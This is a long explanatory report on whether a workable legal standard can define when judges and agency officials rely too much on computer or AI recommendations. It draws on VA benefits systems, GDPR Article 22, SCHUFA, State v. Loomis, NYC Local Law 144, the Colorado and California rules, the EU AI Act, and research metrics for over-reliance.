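# How Much Reliance on a Computer Is Too Much? Whether a Workable Standard Can Be Set for Judges and Agencies

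## What does it mean for an official to rely too much on a computer?

Judges and government officials now make many decisions with advice from a computer. The advice may be a number, a summary of the file, or a finished draft written by artificial intelligence (AI). Many laws still require a human to decide. That requirement loses its point if the human signs whatever the machine produces, so lawyers, researchers and public agencies have tried to work out how much reliance is too much. They disagree about whether anyone can state the answer in terms that officials could follow and courts could enforce.

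A benefits official has 100 disability claims to decide, and a computer recommends granting or refusing each one. The official can read the whole file and reject the recommendation. The official follows the recommendation in 97 claims and rejects it in three. Those figures alone do not show whether the official did the job. The program may have made three mistakes, all of which the official caught, or the official may have read only three files.

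### The range of reliance

Reliance means letting a computer's output shape one's own decision. It comes in degrees, and the same official could work at any of these points:

| What the computer supplies | What the official still does |
|---|---|
| A fact, such as last year's earnings | Weighs it with everything else and decides |
| A summary of the file | Decides, on evidence that the program selected |
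| A score, such as an 80 percent chance that the claim is valid | Works out what the score means for this claim |
| A recommendation to grant or refuse | Agrees or disagrees |
| A draft decision with reasons | Edits, rewrites or approves the text |
| A finished decision | Signs |

In criminal courts, the score is usually a risk score, a numerical estimate of how likely a person is, for example, to reoffend or miss a court date.

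In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) rank nine possible uses of AI in unemployment insurance by their probable influence on the outcome. The list runs from gathering documents into a single file and turning scanned pages into text, through flagging suspected fraud and preparing preliminary decisions for human review, to systems that decide claims alone. They ask at which stage the influence becomes "significant" but offer no dividing point.

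The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used or planned systems at several points along this range. According to the military news outlet The War Horse, one VA program compiles a summary sheet of evidence for the claims processor who decides a veteran's disability rating. A second program would have proposed the rating itself for the processor to review and approve, but the department has paused it indefinitely. A third system goes further and creates decisions, awards and notification letters for veterans' survivors. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) found legal or procedural problems in almost all of the automated decisions and letters.

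A program low on the range can still have a large influence on a decision. Paul Shute, a former VA official, told The War Horse that gathering and digesting the evidence had taken about 86 percent of the time a claim was pending, while the decision itself was one of the quickest steps. A program that only summarises evidence therefore takes over much of the work that used to come before a decision. In 2023 the inspector general found that the VA's summary program had missed relevant information and identified false evidence, which led to inaccurate decisions. The department has since changed the program to the inspector general's satisfaction. Even so, an official can disagree with a recommendation more easily than with a summary, because the official can't tell from a summary what it leaves out.

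### Over-reliance and its neighbours

Over-reliance means following a computer's output when one should not, so the definition depends on a standard for when one should. Researchers usually use accuracy as that standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice from an AI system and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

Suppose that the program is wrong in ten of the 100 claims. An official who accepts everything over-relies ten times. A second official happens to override exactly the ten wrong recommendations, so every claim comes out right. A third overrides ten correct recommendations and accepts the ten wrong ones, so 20 claims come out wrong. The second and third officials have the same override rate, which is the share of cases in which the human departs from the recommendation. According to *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*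 (2026), researchers have not agreed on a single right rate of acceptance, so they often define over-reliance by whether the advice was correct.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a wider definition, which also counts inappropriately delegating a decision to an AI system. Delegation here means handing a decision to someone or something other than the person legally responsible for making it. If the official signed the 90 claims that the program got right without reading them, that is not overreliance under the accuracy definition, but a claimant with a legal right to a human decision could object to how all 90 were decided. Applying the accuracy definition requires knowing the right answer to each claim, while applying the wider one requires knowing what the official did.

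Automation bias is the tendency to give a computer's output more weight than it deserves, or to stop looking for contrary evidence. Over-reliance, by contrast, is what a person did in a particular case. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe as premature distrust of automated outputs. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites a 1997 typology in which Parasuraman and Riley already treated the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation as opposite failures.

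The same paper describes over-reliance as typically unintentional, but rubber-stamping, which means formally approving a computer's output without considering the case, can be deliberate. An official with too many claims to review may know that nobody has read the files. A warning about automation bias might help an official who trusts the program too much, but it would do little for one who has no time to check it.

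Many agencies answer worries about over-reliance by pointing to a human in the loop, a person who takes part in a partly automated decision and usually has power to change the result. At the VA, that power may have had little effect in practice. Bailey (2016), drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, wrote in *Robo-Bureaucrats* that the department's raters decided 1.4 million ratings in 2014 and overrode the computer in fewer than 2 percent of them. Managers pressed raters to accept the automated result, and each override went to a supervisor. The system also paid more than human raters had, which Bailey attributes to its inability to detect exaggerated symptoms. These facts make over-reliance likely, though the low override rate alone would not have established it, since a very accurate program would also be overridden rarely.

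A decade later the department's watchdog examined the opposite kind of error. The Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), which handles these claims, gives its staff rules-based software with calculators and warning messages, which they may override. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) estimated that staff made 50,800 overrides in six months of 2024. The reviewers examined five types of override and found no errors in their samples of three. In the other two, which concerned repeat medical examinations and rating the same symptoms twice, about 37 percent of overrides were unwarranted or lacked a valid justification. In one case a processor dismissed a warning against a repeat examination and kept a veteran at a 100 percent rating when the regulation called for 10 percent, which led to about $16,000 in overpaid benefits.

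So an official who overrides the computer has not necessarily exercised good judgment. But the VA OIG review did not measure how often staff accepted a calculator result they should have changed, because it sampled only overrides.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between limits written as rules and limits written as standards. A rule draws a clear line in advance, as a speed limit does. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, is a test that someone must apply case by case. A rule for the benefits official might be "Open the claimant's file before you open the recommendation," while a standard might be "Give every claim genuine consideration."

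A rule that officials must open the file is easy to understand, and a computer log would show whether they complied. But an official can open a file without reading any of it, and one who already knows the claimant's history well can break the rule without doing any harm. A standard that officials must read enough of the file would also cover an official who opened it and ignored it. However, nobody can say beforehand how much reading is enough, and two reviewers may judge the same conduct differently. Both the rule and the standard need a threshold at which permitted reliance becomes forbidden.

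A legal text can combine a rule with a standard. In 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, proposed safeguards for AI used to "control or meaningfully influence" decisions about government benefits and other matters. Deciding whether an influence is meaningful takes judgment, as applying a standard does, but if it is meaningful, all the safeguards apply, as under a rule. Martin and colleagues object that a broad reading would cover software that only checks whether a form is blank. They would match scrutiny to the system's autonomy, citing *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, for the principle that the procedure owed to a person should depend on the risk involved. The final 2024 memo kept the yes-or-no structure.

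The proposal matches safeguards to tools more closely, but it does not settle how a person may use a tool. Two officials can receive the same draft decision, and one may rewrite it while the other signs it without reading it.

### Cuéllar's statement of the problem

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar gave an early account of the difficulty in 2016 and 2017, while he was a justice of the California Supreme Court. He used the word "cyberdelegation" for reliance on computer programs to make government decisions. In The Regulatory Review's *The Surprising Use of Automation by Regulatory Agencies* (2016), he began with the errors of human officials, who hold biases, misjudge probabilities and miss patterns in data. One of his examples was the veterans' disability software, which reportedly calculated a rating from zero to 100 percent solely from the symptoms a veteran reported on a questionnaire. He wrote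 that the software had in essence taken over that responsibility from human raters.

The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for Cyberdelegation and Its Risks* gives his reasons for concern. A program needs a goal, and people who agree on a general aim often disagree about what it requires. For instance, everyone may want economic sanctions to change another country's behaviour, but carrying them out involves political trade-offs. An expert system would make those trade-offs implicitly, through its method of analysis, without anyone having to argue for them.

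Cuéllar also doubted that every departure from textbook rationality is a defect. People tend to give one person's story more weight than aggregate statistics. This tendency may be integral to empathy and to an official's ability to explain a decision to the public, though a programmer might treat it as a bias to remove. He also worried about deliberation, in which officials and citizens exchange reasons they can understand and then accept or reject. If a program chose which foreign food plants to inspect and could not give careful reasons, importers and consumers would have no reasons to contest. He added the risk of cyberattack, and warned that an agency whose expertise erodes will pay heavily to recover it. Officials who have lost the skill to decide without the program will also find it hard to obey a limit on their reliance on it.

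Officials can come to rely too much on a computer without anyone choosing to hand over power. In The Regulatory Review's *Machines as Bureaucrats*, Cuéllar imagined programs that begin as modest aids for judges in disability cases, then displace supervisors and eventually the heads of agencies.

Cuéllar (2017), in *A Simpler World?*, described "an exceedingly blurry line between computer-assisted human choice and human-ratified computer choice". He argued that senior officials relied on advisers long before computers existed, and that it is hard to separate laudable reliance on an adviser from letting the adviser decide. Courts mostly avoid the question through the presumption of regularity, which means they assume officials did their duty properly unless there is strong evidence otherwise. Cuéllar saw no obvious reason why the line would be easier to draw when officials rely on a computer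 instead.

He found older lawsuits in which a business could be at fault for relying on a computer too much or for using one too little. In 1986 the Supreme Court of Georgia left it to a jury to decide whether a business had been negligent in relying solely on its computer's records. A few years earlier an Arizona appeals court had upheld a verdict against a trucking company that could have set up a program to check its drivers' logbooks but had not done so.

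Cuéllar was certain about the extreme case, writing that a human who relies entirely on a program to decide when to use force is "analytically indistinguishable from an autonomous weapon". For the middle of the range, he claimed that the line is hard to draw, not that it is impossible. In *Deciding Whether Software Will Eat the Bureaucracy* (The Regulatory Review, 2016), he made some proposals for closer court review but conceded that "no simple compass or rubric exists" for the wider choices about automation. In *A Common Law for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he expected courts to face the matter one dispute at a time, and predicted lawsuits over whether a driver acted reasonably in relying on a self-driving car, or an organisation in delegating a safety question to a neural network.

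### Four tests of a workable standard

A limit on reliance is workable only if someone can define it, an outsider can check it, people can follow it in practice, and following it does some good. The VBA requires staff to justify every override. This rule restricts departures from the computer rather than reliance on it, but it has the same difficulties.

The agency had published no guidance on what a valid justification should contain. When VA OIG asked, officials replied that a valid justification would explain how the action "has a correct, acceptable, or reasonable basis". A processor can't tell from that answer whether one sentence is enough. The agency has since agreed to write guidance.

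Checking how officials use a computer depends on having a clear standard. A VBA quality consultant told the reviewers that staff would have to know what counts as valid before anyone could cite them for an error. Checking also depends on having records and people to read them. The software logged every override, but one regional office had more than 15,000 awaiting review. The log shows that an official overrode the computer, but not how carefully the official thought about it.

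Working conditions, as well as psychology, affect whether people can follow a limit on reliance. An official who has four minutes for each claim cannot reconsider it from scratch, however clearly the duty is worded. Pressure from managers can have the same effect, as it apparently did on the raters in 2014.

A limit can pass those three tests and still achieve nothing. Suppose that an agency makes its officials wait 60 seconds before they accept a recommendation. The limit is clear, the agency can check compliance in a log, and anyone can obey it, but officials can wait without examining the claim. VA OIG estimated that in about 4,700 of the overrides in veterans' claims, the official was right to depart from the software and only the justification was inadequate. Better justifications would have helped reviewers learn why staff override the program, but they would not have improved the decisions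 themselves. A limit can also do damage if it leads officials to override the computer more often in claims where it was right.

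## What limits have laws already put into words?

Few laws state how much an official may rely on a computer. Most laws on the subject instead define when a decision counts as automated, or when a computer's output matters enough to trigger extra duties. Lawmakers have done this in three ways. European data protection law uses the word "solely", which makes the test whether a human took part. Other laws use phrases such as "determinative factor", "principal basis" and "materially influence", which make the test how much the output counted. More recently, California and the United Kingdom have tried to specify what sort of human involvement is enough.

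Some of these laws forbid relying on a computer beyond a set limit, while others allow it on certain conditions. A Wisconsin judge may not let a risk score settle certain questions, and the EU forbids solely automated decisions unless an exception applies. In New York City, California and Colorado, an organisation may rely on the computer as heavily as it likes if it gives notice, commissions an audit or offers an appeal. An organisation that wants to avoid these duties therefore has a reason to understate its reliance.

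### "Solely" and the nominal human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The right covers only decisions that have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as the refusal of a benefit. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A 1995 directive had stated the right in nearly the same words.

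An agency could get around a literal reading of "solely" by having an official sign each result of a fully automated process and saying that a human took part. The EU's data protection authorities tried to close this gap in guidelines that they revised in 2018. They wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. That reading covers the official who signs without reading, but it is less clear-cut than "solely" seemed to be, because someone now has to judge whether the human's part in the decision was real.

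The leading judgment on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The lender could not have told her the weighting either, because lenders generally do not know how an agency calculates its scores.

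The judges held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. They relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans "in almost all cases", which gave the score "a determining role". They reasoned that a narrower reading would make Article 22 easy to circumvent, because the agency could call its score a preparatory step.

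The ruling makes it less useful to add a nominal human decision-maker, because it was based on how regularly refusals followed poor scores, not on what the bank's staff were thinking. However, the phrase "draws strongly" came from the German court's question, and the CJEU attached no percentage to it. Mondaq published a commentary asking what the phrase means in practice.

The finding in SCHUFA about "almost all cases" concerned only refusals, so it may not cover the benefits official who read every file and followed 97 of 100 recommendations. The three recommendations that the official rejected could be the only refusals the program proposed. The judges were also worried about an arrangement with three parties, in which the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone. A claimant whose agency runs its own program can at least ask the agency for one, so a court might treat an in-house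 score differently.

The UK inherited Article 22 and rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new text, which took effect in February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act names one factor that anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, which is how far the decision was produced by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers may also make regulations specifying which cases count as meaningful involvement.

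The same Act relaxed the restrictions on solely automated decisions. Organisations may now make most of them if they inform people, let them contest the result and provide human intervention on request. A general ban remains for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, with exceptions for explicit consent and for some decisions that the law requires or authorises. Disability claims depend on health records, so the definition of a solely automated decision still matters a good deal to the benefits official.

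The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules*, which govern how businesses profile consumers, divide automated processing into "Solely Automated", "Human Reviewed" and "Human Involved". A decision counts as "Human Involved" only if a person meaningfully considers the data or the output and can change the result. If a person merely looks over the output, the consumer can still opt out, just as if nobody had looked. A business therefore can't remove the opt-out by hiring someone just to click "approve", although it can still argue that the person's consideration was meaningful.

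California's privacy regulator tried to describe the human's work in more detail. Its rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) cover tools that "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a tool does so if the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person has to meet three conditions:

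- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

An outsider could check the first condition against training records and the third against a job description. An official who signs without reading would fail the second, but compliance with that condition leaves the least evidence. The regulator had earlier proposed a broader test that also covered tools whose output was "a key factor" in a human's decision, but dropped it in 2025. The ADMT duties apply from 1 January 2027, and only to businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data use.

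### Words of weight

A person can take part in a decision and still give the computer's output far too much weight. Some lawmakers and courts have therefore tried to limit how much weight that person may give it.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court made the best-known American attempt in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The trial judge had referred to Eric Loomis's high scores on COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, when sentencing him. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because the company kept its method secret. The court upheld his sentence but restricted how judges could use such scores. It held that a score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely and effectively outside prison (quoted in Huq, *A Right to a Human Decision*). Judges also may not use the score to decide whether to imprison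 someone or for how long, and they must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The trial judge had said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin court accepted that. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in a separate opinion that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not rely on it. Sentencing remarks that mention a high score alongside a long criminal record would usually read the same whether the judge had considered the score or relied on it. Huq, who would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", wrote in 2020 that no jurisdiction had precisely defined a right to a human decision.

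New York City went further than the Wisconsin court in spelling out what weight means. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. Employers who use such a tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which has enforced the law since July 2023, wrote a rule defining the phrase. The law applies if an employer does any of the following:

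- relies solely on the tool's score, ranking or other simplified output;
- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a human's decision.

The condition about weight makes sense if the employer has written down a formula. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft published in August, gives an example in which a rejected job candidate learns that the computer's score was "equally weighted" with scores from the employees who did the interview.

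Even written weights can mislead. Suppose an employer ranks candidates by a total that is 60 percent interview mark and 40 percent computer score. The interview has the larger weight, so the tool appears to fall outside New York's condition. But if every interviewer gives marks between 70 and 75 out of 100, the interview can shift a candidate's total by at most three points. Computer scores that run from 0 to 100 can shift it by up to 40, so they determine almost the whole ranking.

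An employer can also change the legal result by regrouping the criteria. A computer score worth 30 percent outweighs any one of seven interview questions worth 10 percent each. If the employer combines the seven questions into one interview mark worth 70 percent, the computer score is no longer the heaviest criterion, though no candidate's total has changed.

The benefits official has no formula. Suppose that a medical report and the program's recommendation both point towards refusing a claim, and that either alone would have persuaded the official. If "determinative" means that the result would have been different without that factor, neither was determinative, because the official would still have refused because of the other. If instead the official would have refused only when both pointed towards refusal, both were determinative. The question of which weighed more has no clear answer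 in either case. The recommendation may also have changed how the official read the report, in which case the two were not separate influences.

Every formula that compares weights has this difficulty, because it assumes that a mind contains quantities like those in the employer's total. Officials could estimate the weights when asked, but nobody could check their estimates. New York's condition about overruling a human conclusion is easier to apply. If an interviewer has written "hire" and the employer rejects the candidate because of the score, there is a written record of the conclusion that was overruled.

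US federal guidance also looks at how much weight an AI's output carries in a decision. The Office of Management and Budget first proposed the words "meaningfully influence", but its final 2024 memo defined the AI that needed safeguards as AI whose output served as "a principal basis" for a decision. Memo M-25-21 replaced that memo in April 2025 and kept the phrase "a principal basis". AI that meets this definition and has a significant effect on people's rights or safety counts as "high-impact". Agencies had until April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to such systems, including testing before use, staff training, human oversight and a route of appeal.

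The memo refers to "a" principal basis, so a decision can presumably have more than one. An agency might call the program's recommendation and the medical evidence two principal bases, or it might describe the recommendation as background to the evidence. The agency also has to classify its use of a system before anyone knows whether a particular official will read the files.

### Colorado's search for a definition

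Colorado's lawmakers have publicly worked through more of these difficulties than any others, and have already changed their wording once. The state's 2024 AI Act covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and government services. The Act defined that phrase more loosely than it sounds, as a factor that assists in making the decision and is "capable of altering the outcome", so almost any recommendation would have qualified.

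The 2024 Act never took effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that its start date moved from February to 30 June 2026 before the legislature replaced it. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute the change to complaints from industry and the federal government. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

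The new Act covers technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The technology's output must be "a non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and must affect the outcome. An organisation that uses technology in this way must notify people. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation must also describe the technology's role and, on request, offer human review where commercially reasonable.

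CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, called this a much lower threshold than California's. A tool that only makes recommendations can meet it even if a human keeps full authority. But the legislature excluded tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or draft information for human review. That exclusion could cover a program like the VA's, which summarises the evidence for a disability claim.

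The Act left it to the state's attorney general to clarify when an influence is material. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of "de minimis" for comment. Under Standard 1, a factor would be de minimis only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under Standard 2, it would be de minimis if it was "not a substantial factor", and it might qualify if other information "played a significantly larger role". Standard 2 would therefore explain the Act's new phrase using "substantial factor", the phrase the legislature had just repealed. It also stretches the ordinary meaning of "de minimis", since an output could matter a good deal and still count for significantly less than the other information.

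Under both versions, the law would presume material influence if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker saw it before or during the decision, and the outcome was consistent with it. An investigator could establish all three facts from a log, without measuring how much weight the decision-maker gave the output. The organisation could then try to rebut the presumption with evidence of how the decision-maker reached the decision.

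The department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft on 6 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed that choice in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules* but objected that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". The presumption would cover a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool. Consumer groups and EPIC, a privacy organisation, urged the department to make the rules stronger.

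The objection is correct about the presumption. Suppose the benefits program is right about 90 of 100 claims. A careful official who decides all 100 correctly without help from the program will agree with it 90 times, and one who signs every recommendation will agree 100 times. If both have the recommendations on screen as they work, the presumption covers 90 of the first official's decisions and all 100 of the second's, so it barely distinguishes them.

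The two standards differ on what evidence can rebut the presumption. Standard 1 listed, as an example, evidence that the decision-maker "recorded an independent judgment" before the output was available, which a dated entry in the file would prove. The conditions in Standard 2 are instead an independent review of substantial information, an outcome consistent with that information, and a decision-maker with enough authority and understanding. An official who saw the recommendation and then skimmed the file for something to support it could appear to meet all three. The interim draft also accepts other evidence made at the time of the decision, so a dated entry should still help, but an organisation can make its case without one.

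Crenshaw wanted the department to drop the condition about consistent outcomes and rely on the "significantly larger role" test. Outsiders can check that condition, but without it the rule would depend on a comparison of weights that they cannot check.

When someone asks for a human review, the Colorado General Assembly's Act also requires the reviewer to consider the available primary evidence and to be a person who "does not default to the system output". This comes closer than "materially influence" to describing an official who relies too much on a computer. But it leaves open how to tell a reviewer who defaults to the output from one who examines each case and keeps finding the output correct.

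### Who has complied with Local Law 144?

Researchers and auditors have counted public signs of compliance for only one of these American texts on automated decisions, New York City's law. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found bias audits from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3 percent).

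The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools. Others may use them but have concluded that the output never outweighs every other criterion, in which case the law requires no audit or notice. Employers make that judgment themselves and don't have to publish or report it. Wright and colleagues called this situation "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach.

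The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in two years, and the city's telephone helpline misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls on the subject.

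Poor enforcement explains part of this record. The auditors looked at the same companies as the city and found many more potential breaches, so a more determined regulator could have done better with the same wording. But the definition makes enforcement harder, because a regulator has to know how an employer weighed the output before it can tell whether the law applies. Candidates who received no notice are also unlikely to know they have anything to complain about.

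### A warning about automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act explicitly addresses over-reliance. It requires the makers of high-risk AI to design systems that people can oversee effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits and helping judges research and interpret facts and law.

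Article 14 sets no threshold at which giving in to automation bias becomes a breach. A benefits official could attend a course on the bias, pass a test on it and then approve all 100 recommendations. The official would be aware of the bias and might still be giving in to it. The Act is more exact about identifying people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Generally, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. An auditor can check that two people confirmed the match, but not how carefully they looked.

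The Act does set a limit on weight elsewhere, in Article 6. A system on the high-risk list can avoid being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption covers, for example, systems that do preparatory or narrow procedural tasks, but never systems that profile people. The EU will therefore face some of the same questions as Colorado about what counts as a material influence.

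None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions a political agreement that May to delay the EU Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the amendment has become law. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits decisions, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

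### The benefits official under each formula

Suppose the program recommends refusing a disability claim and the official refuses it. The official could have done so in at least three ways: signing without opening the file, reading the file after seeing the recommendation, or recording a refusal before seeing the recommendation. The table gives the likely answers if each formula applied to the benefits office.

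| Formula | Signs unread | Sees the recommendation, then reads the file and agrees | Records a refusal, then sees the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Solely" (EU), read literally | Not automated | Not automated | Not automated |
| "Solely", as EU regulators read it | Automated | Not automated | Not automated |
| "Draws strongly" (SCHUFA) | The recommendation is itself a decision, if refusals almost always follow it | The same | Probably not caught |
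| "Determinative factor" (Wisconsin) | Forbidden | Allowed if other reasons independently support the refusal | Allowed |
| Weighted "more than any other criterion" (New York City) | Covered | Depends on weights that nobody recorded | Not covered |
| No "human involvement" (California) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| "Materially influence" (Colorado's interim draft) | Covered | Presumed covered, but the agency can rebut | Easy to rebut, if the presumption applies |
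| "A principal basis" (US federal memo) | Covered | Unclear | Probably not covered |
| No "meaningful human involvement" (UK) | Automated | Probably not automated | Not automated |

Apart from the literal reading of "solely", the formulas are largely consistent about an official who signs without reading. They mostly do not restrict an official who decides before seeing the recommendation. They differ on an official who sees the recommendation, reads the file and agrees, which is probably how most conscientious officials would work if the recommendation appeared at the top of the screen. California's rule does not cover that official, Colorado's draft presumes that the program had a material influence, and New York's formula depends on a comparison that the official may be unable to make.

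The answers change again if the official first records a decision to grant the claim, then sees the recommendation and refuses. New York's rule would cover this if the official used the output to overrule the earlier conclusion. California would count the official as involved if they had analysed the file and the output, however much the output changed the result. Under Wisconsin's test, the answer would depend on whether the official could give independent reasons for the refusal, and officials can usually find some afterwards.

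Most of the American formulas would not apply to a government benefits office. Local Law 144 covers hiring and promotion, and California's rules cover businesses. Colorado's Act lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, but it places its duties on a "person doing business in Colorado", so it is doubtful whether a state agency is included. The "principal basis" memo does cover a federal official who decides disability claims, but a claimant ordinarily cannot sue an agency for failing to follow guidance from the White House budget office.

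## Can too much reliance be defined and measured in numbers?

Most of the legal formulas depend on how much a computer's output counted in an official's mind, which cannot be observed directly. Researchers who study how people work with AI instead record what a person would have decided alone, what the computer advised, what the person finally decided and which answer was correct. Those four facts are enough to define over-reliance exactly, but researchers define it in several ways that give different results.

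### What an override rate shows

The override rate is the easiest of these measures for an agency to collect, because it requires only the recommendations and the final decisions. Suppose the benefits official decides 100 new claims, each with a yes-or-no answer that a later check reveals. The computer's recommendations are right in 80 of the claims, and the official would have been right in 70 without help.

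An official who never overrides the computer gets 80 claims right. Since there are only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The table shows what happens if the official overrides the computer on 20 claims.

| Computer errors among the 20 overrides | Correct recommendations among them | Claims decided correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 |
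| 4 (the average if the official picks at random) | 16 | 68 |
| 10 | 10 | 80 |
| 15 | 5 | 90 |
| 20 | 0 | 100 |

The override rate is 20 percent in every row, so that rate alone cannot show over-reliance. Overriding helps only if the computer was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out the general version. If the computer is right in a share c of cases and a person follows it in a share f, picked at random, the expected share of correct decisions is:

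f × c + (1 − f) × (1 − c)

In the example, that is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The result rises with f as long as the computer is right more than half the time, so an official who can't tell its good advice from its bad does best by never overriding it.

An override rate is more informative when the computer's accuracy is also known. If 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong, an official who overrides only five leaves at least 15 errors in place. One who overrides more than 40 will do worse than the computer alone, because at most 20 of those overrides can correct errors and the rest introduce new ones. If the VA's software had been wrong in 10 percent of cases in 2014, the raters' reported override rate of under 2 percent would have left at least four fifths of its errors in place.

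Schoeffer and colleagues suggest one definition of over-reliance that uses only these two figures. A person over-relies if they follow the computer more often than it is right. By that test, every official in the table relies to exactly the right extent, including the one who gets only 60 claims right. The researchers therefore also score the quality of the decisions from 0 (the worst result possible at that override rate) to 1 (the best). The official with 68 correct decisions scores 0.2, and the one with 90 scores 0.75.

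Accuracy alone can also mislead. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, people follow 50 percent of a computer's recommendations and are right 50 percent of the time. Two ways of explaining the computer's advice each raise their accuracy to 60 percent, but one lowers the share of recommendations they follow to 30 percent and the other raises it to 90 percent. A supervisor who checked only accuracy would think the two explanations had the same effect.

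### Four ways to handle a disagreement

To learn whether a recommendation changed a decision, a researcher has to know what the person thought beforehand. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a scheme that compares the initial decision, the advice and the final decision. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, set out its four cases, in all of which the person and the computer start by disagreeing:

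| Person's initial decision | Computer's advice | Final decision | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Unchanged | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Unchanged | Incorrect self-reliance |

Researchers turn these counts into two ratios. Of the cases in which the person was right and the computer wrong, "relative self-reliance" is the share in which the person held firm. Of the cases in which the computer was right and the person wrong, "relative AI reliance" is the share in which the person switched. Someone who always ended up with the right answer would score 1 on both.

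The totals in the benefits example don't show how often the official and the computer disagree. Suppose both are right in 55 claims, only the computer is right in 25, only the official is right in 15, and both are wrong in 5. They then disagree on 40 claims. If the official keeps the initial view in 20 of those and is right in 10, the official has kept a correct view in 10 of the 15 claims where only the official was right, so relative self-reliance is 0.67. The official has switched to the computer's correct answer in 15 of the 25 claims where only the computer was right, so relative AI reliance is 0.6.

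The scheme omits the other 60 claims. If the official thinks a claim should fail and the computer then recommends refusal, the official would refuse the claim whether they relied on the computer or ignored it. Von Felten and colleagues write that reliance "cannot be inferred" from such cases. Colorado's draft presumption of material influence would cover many of them.

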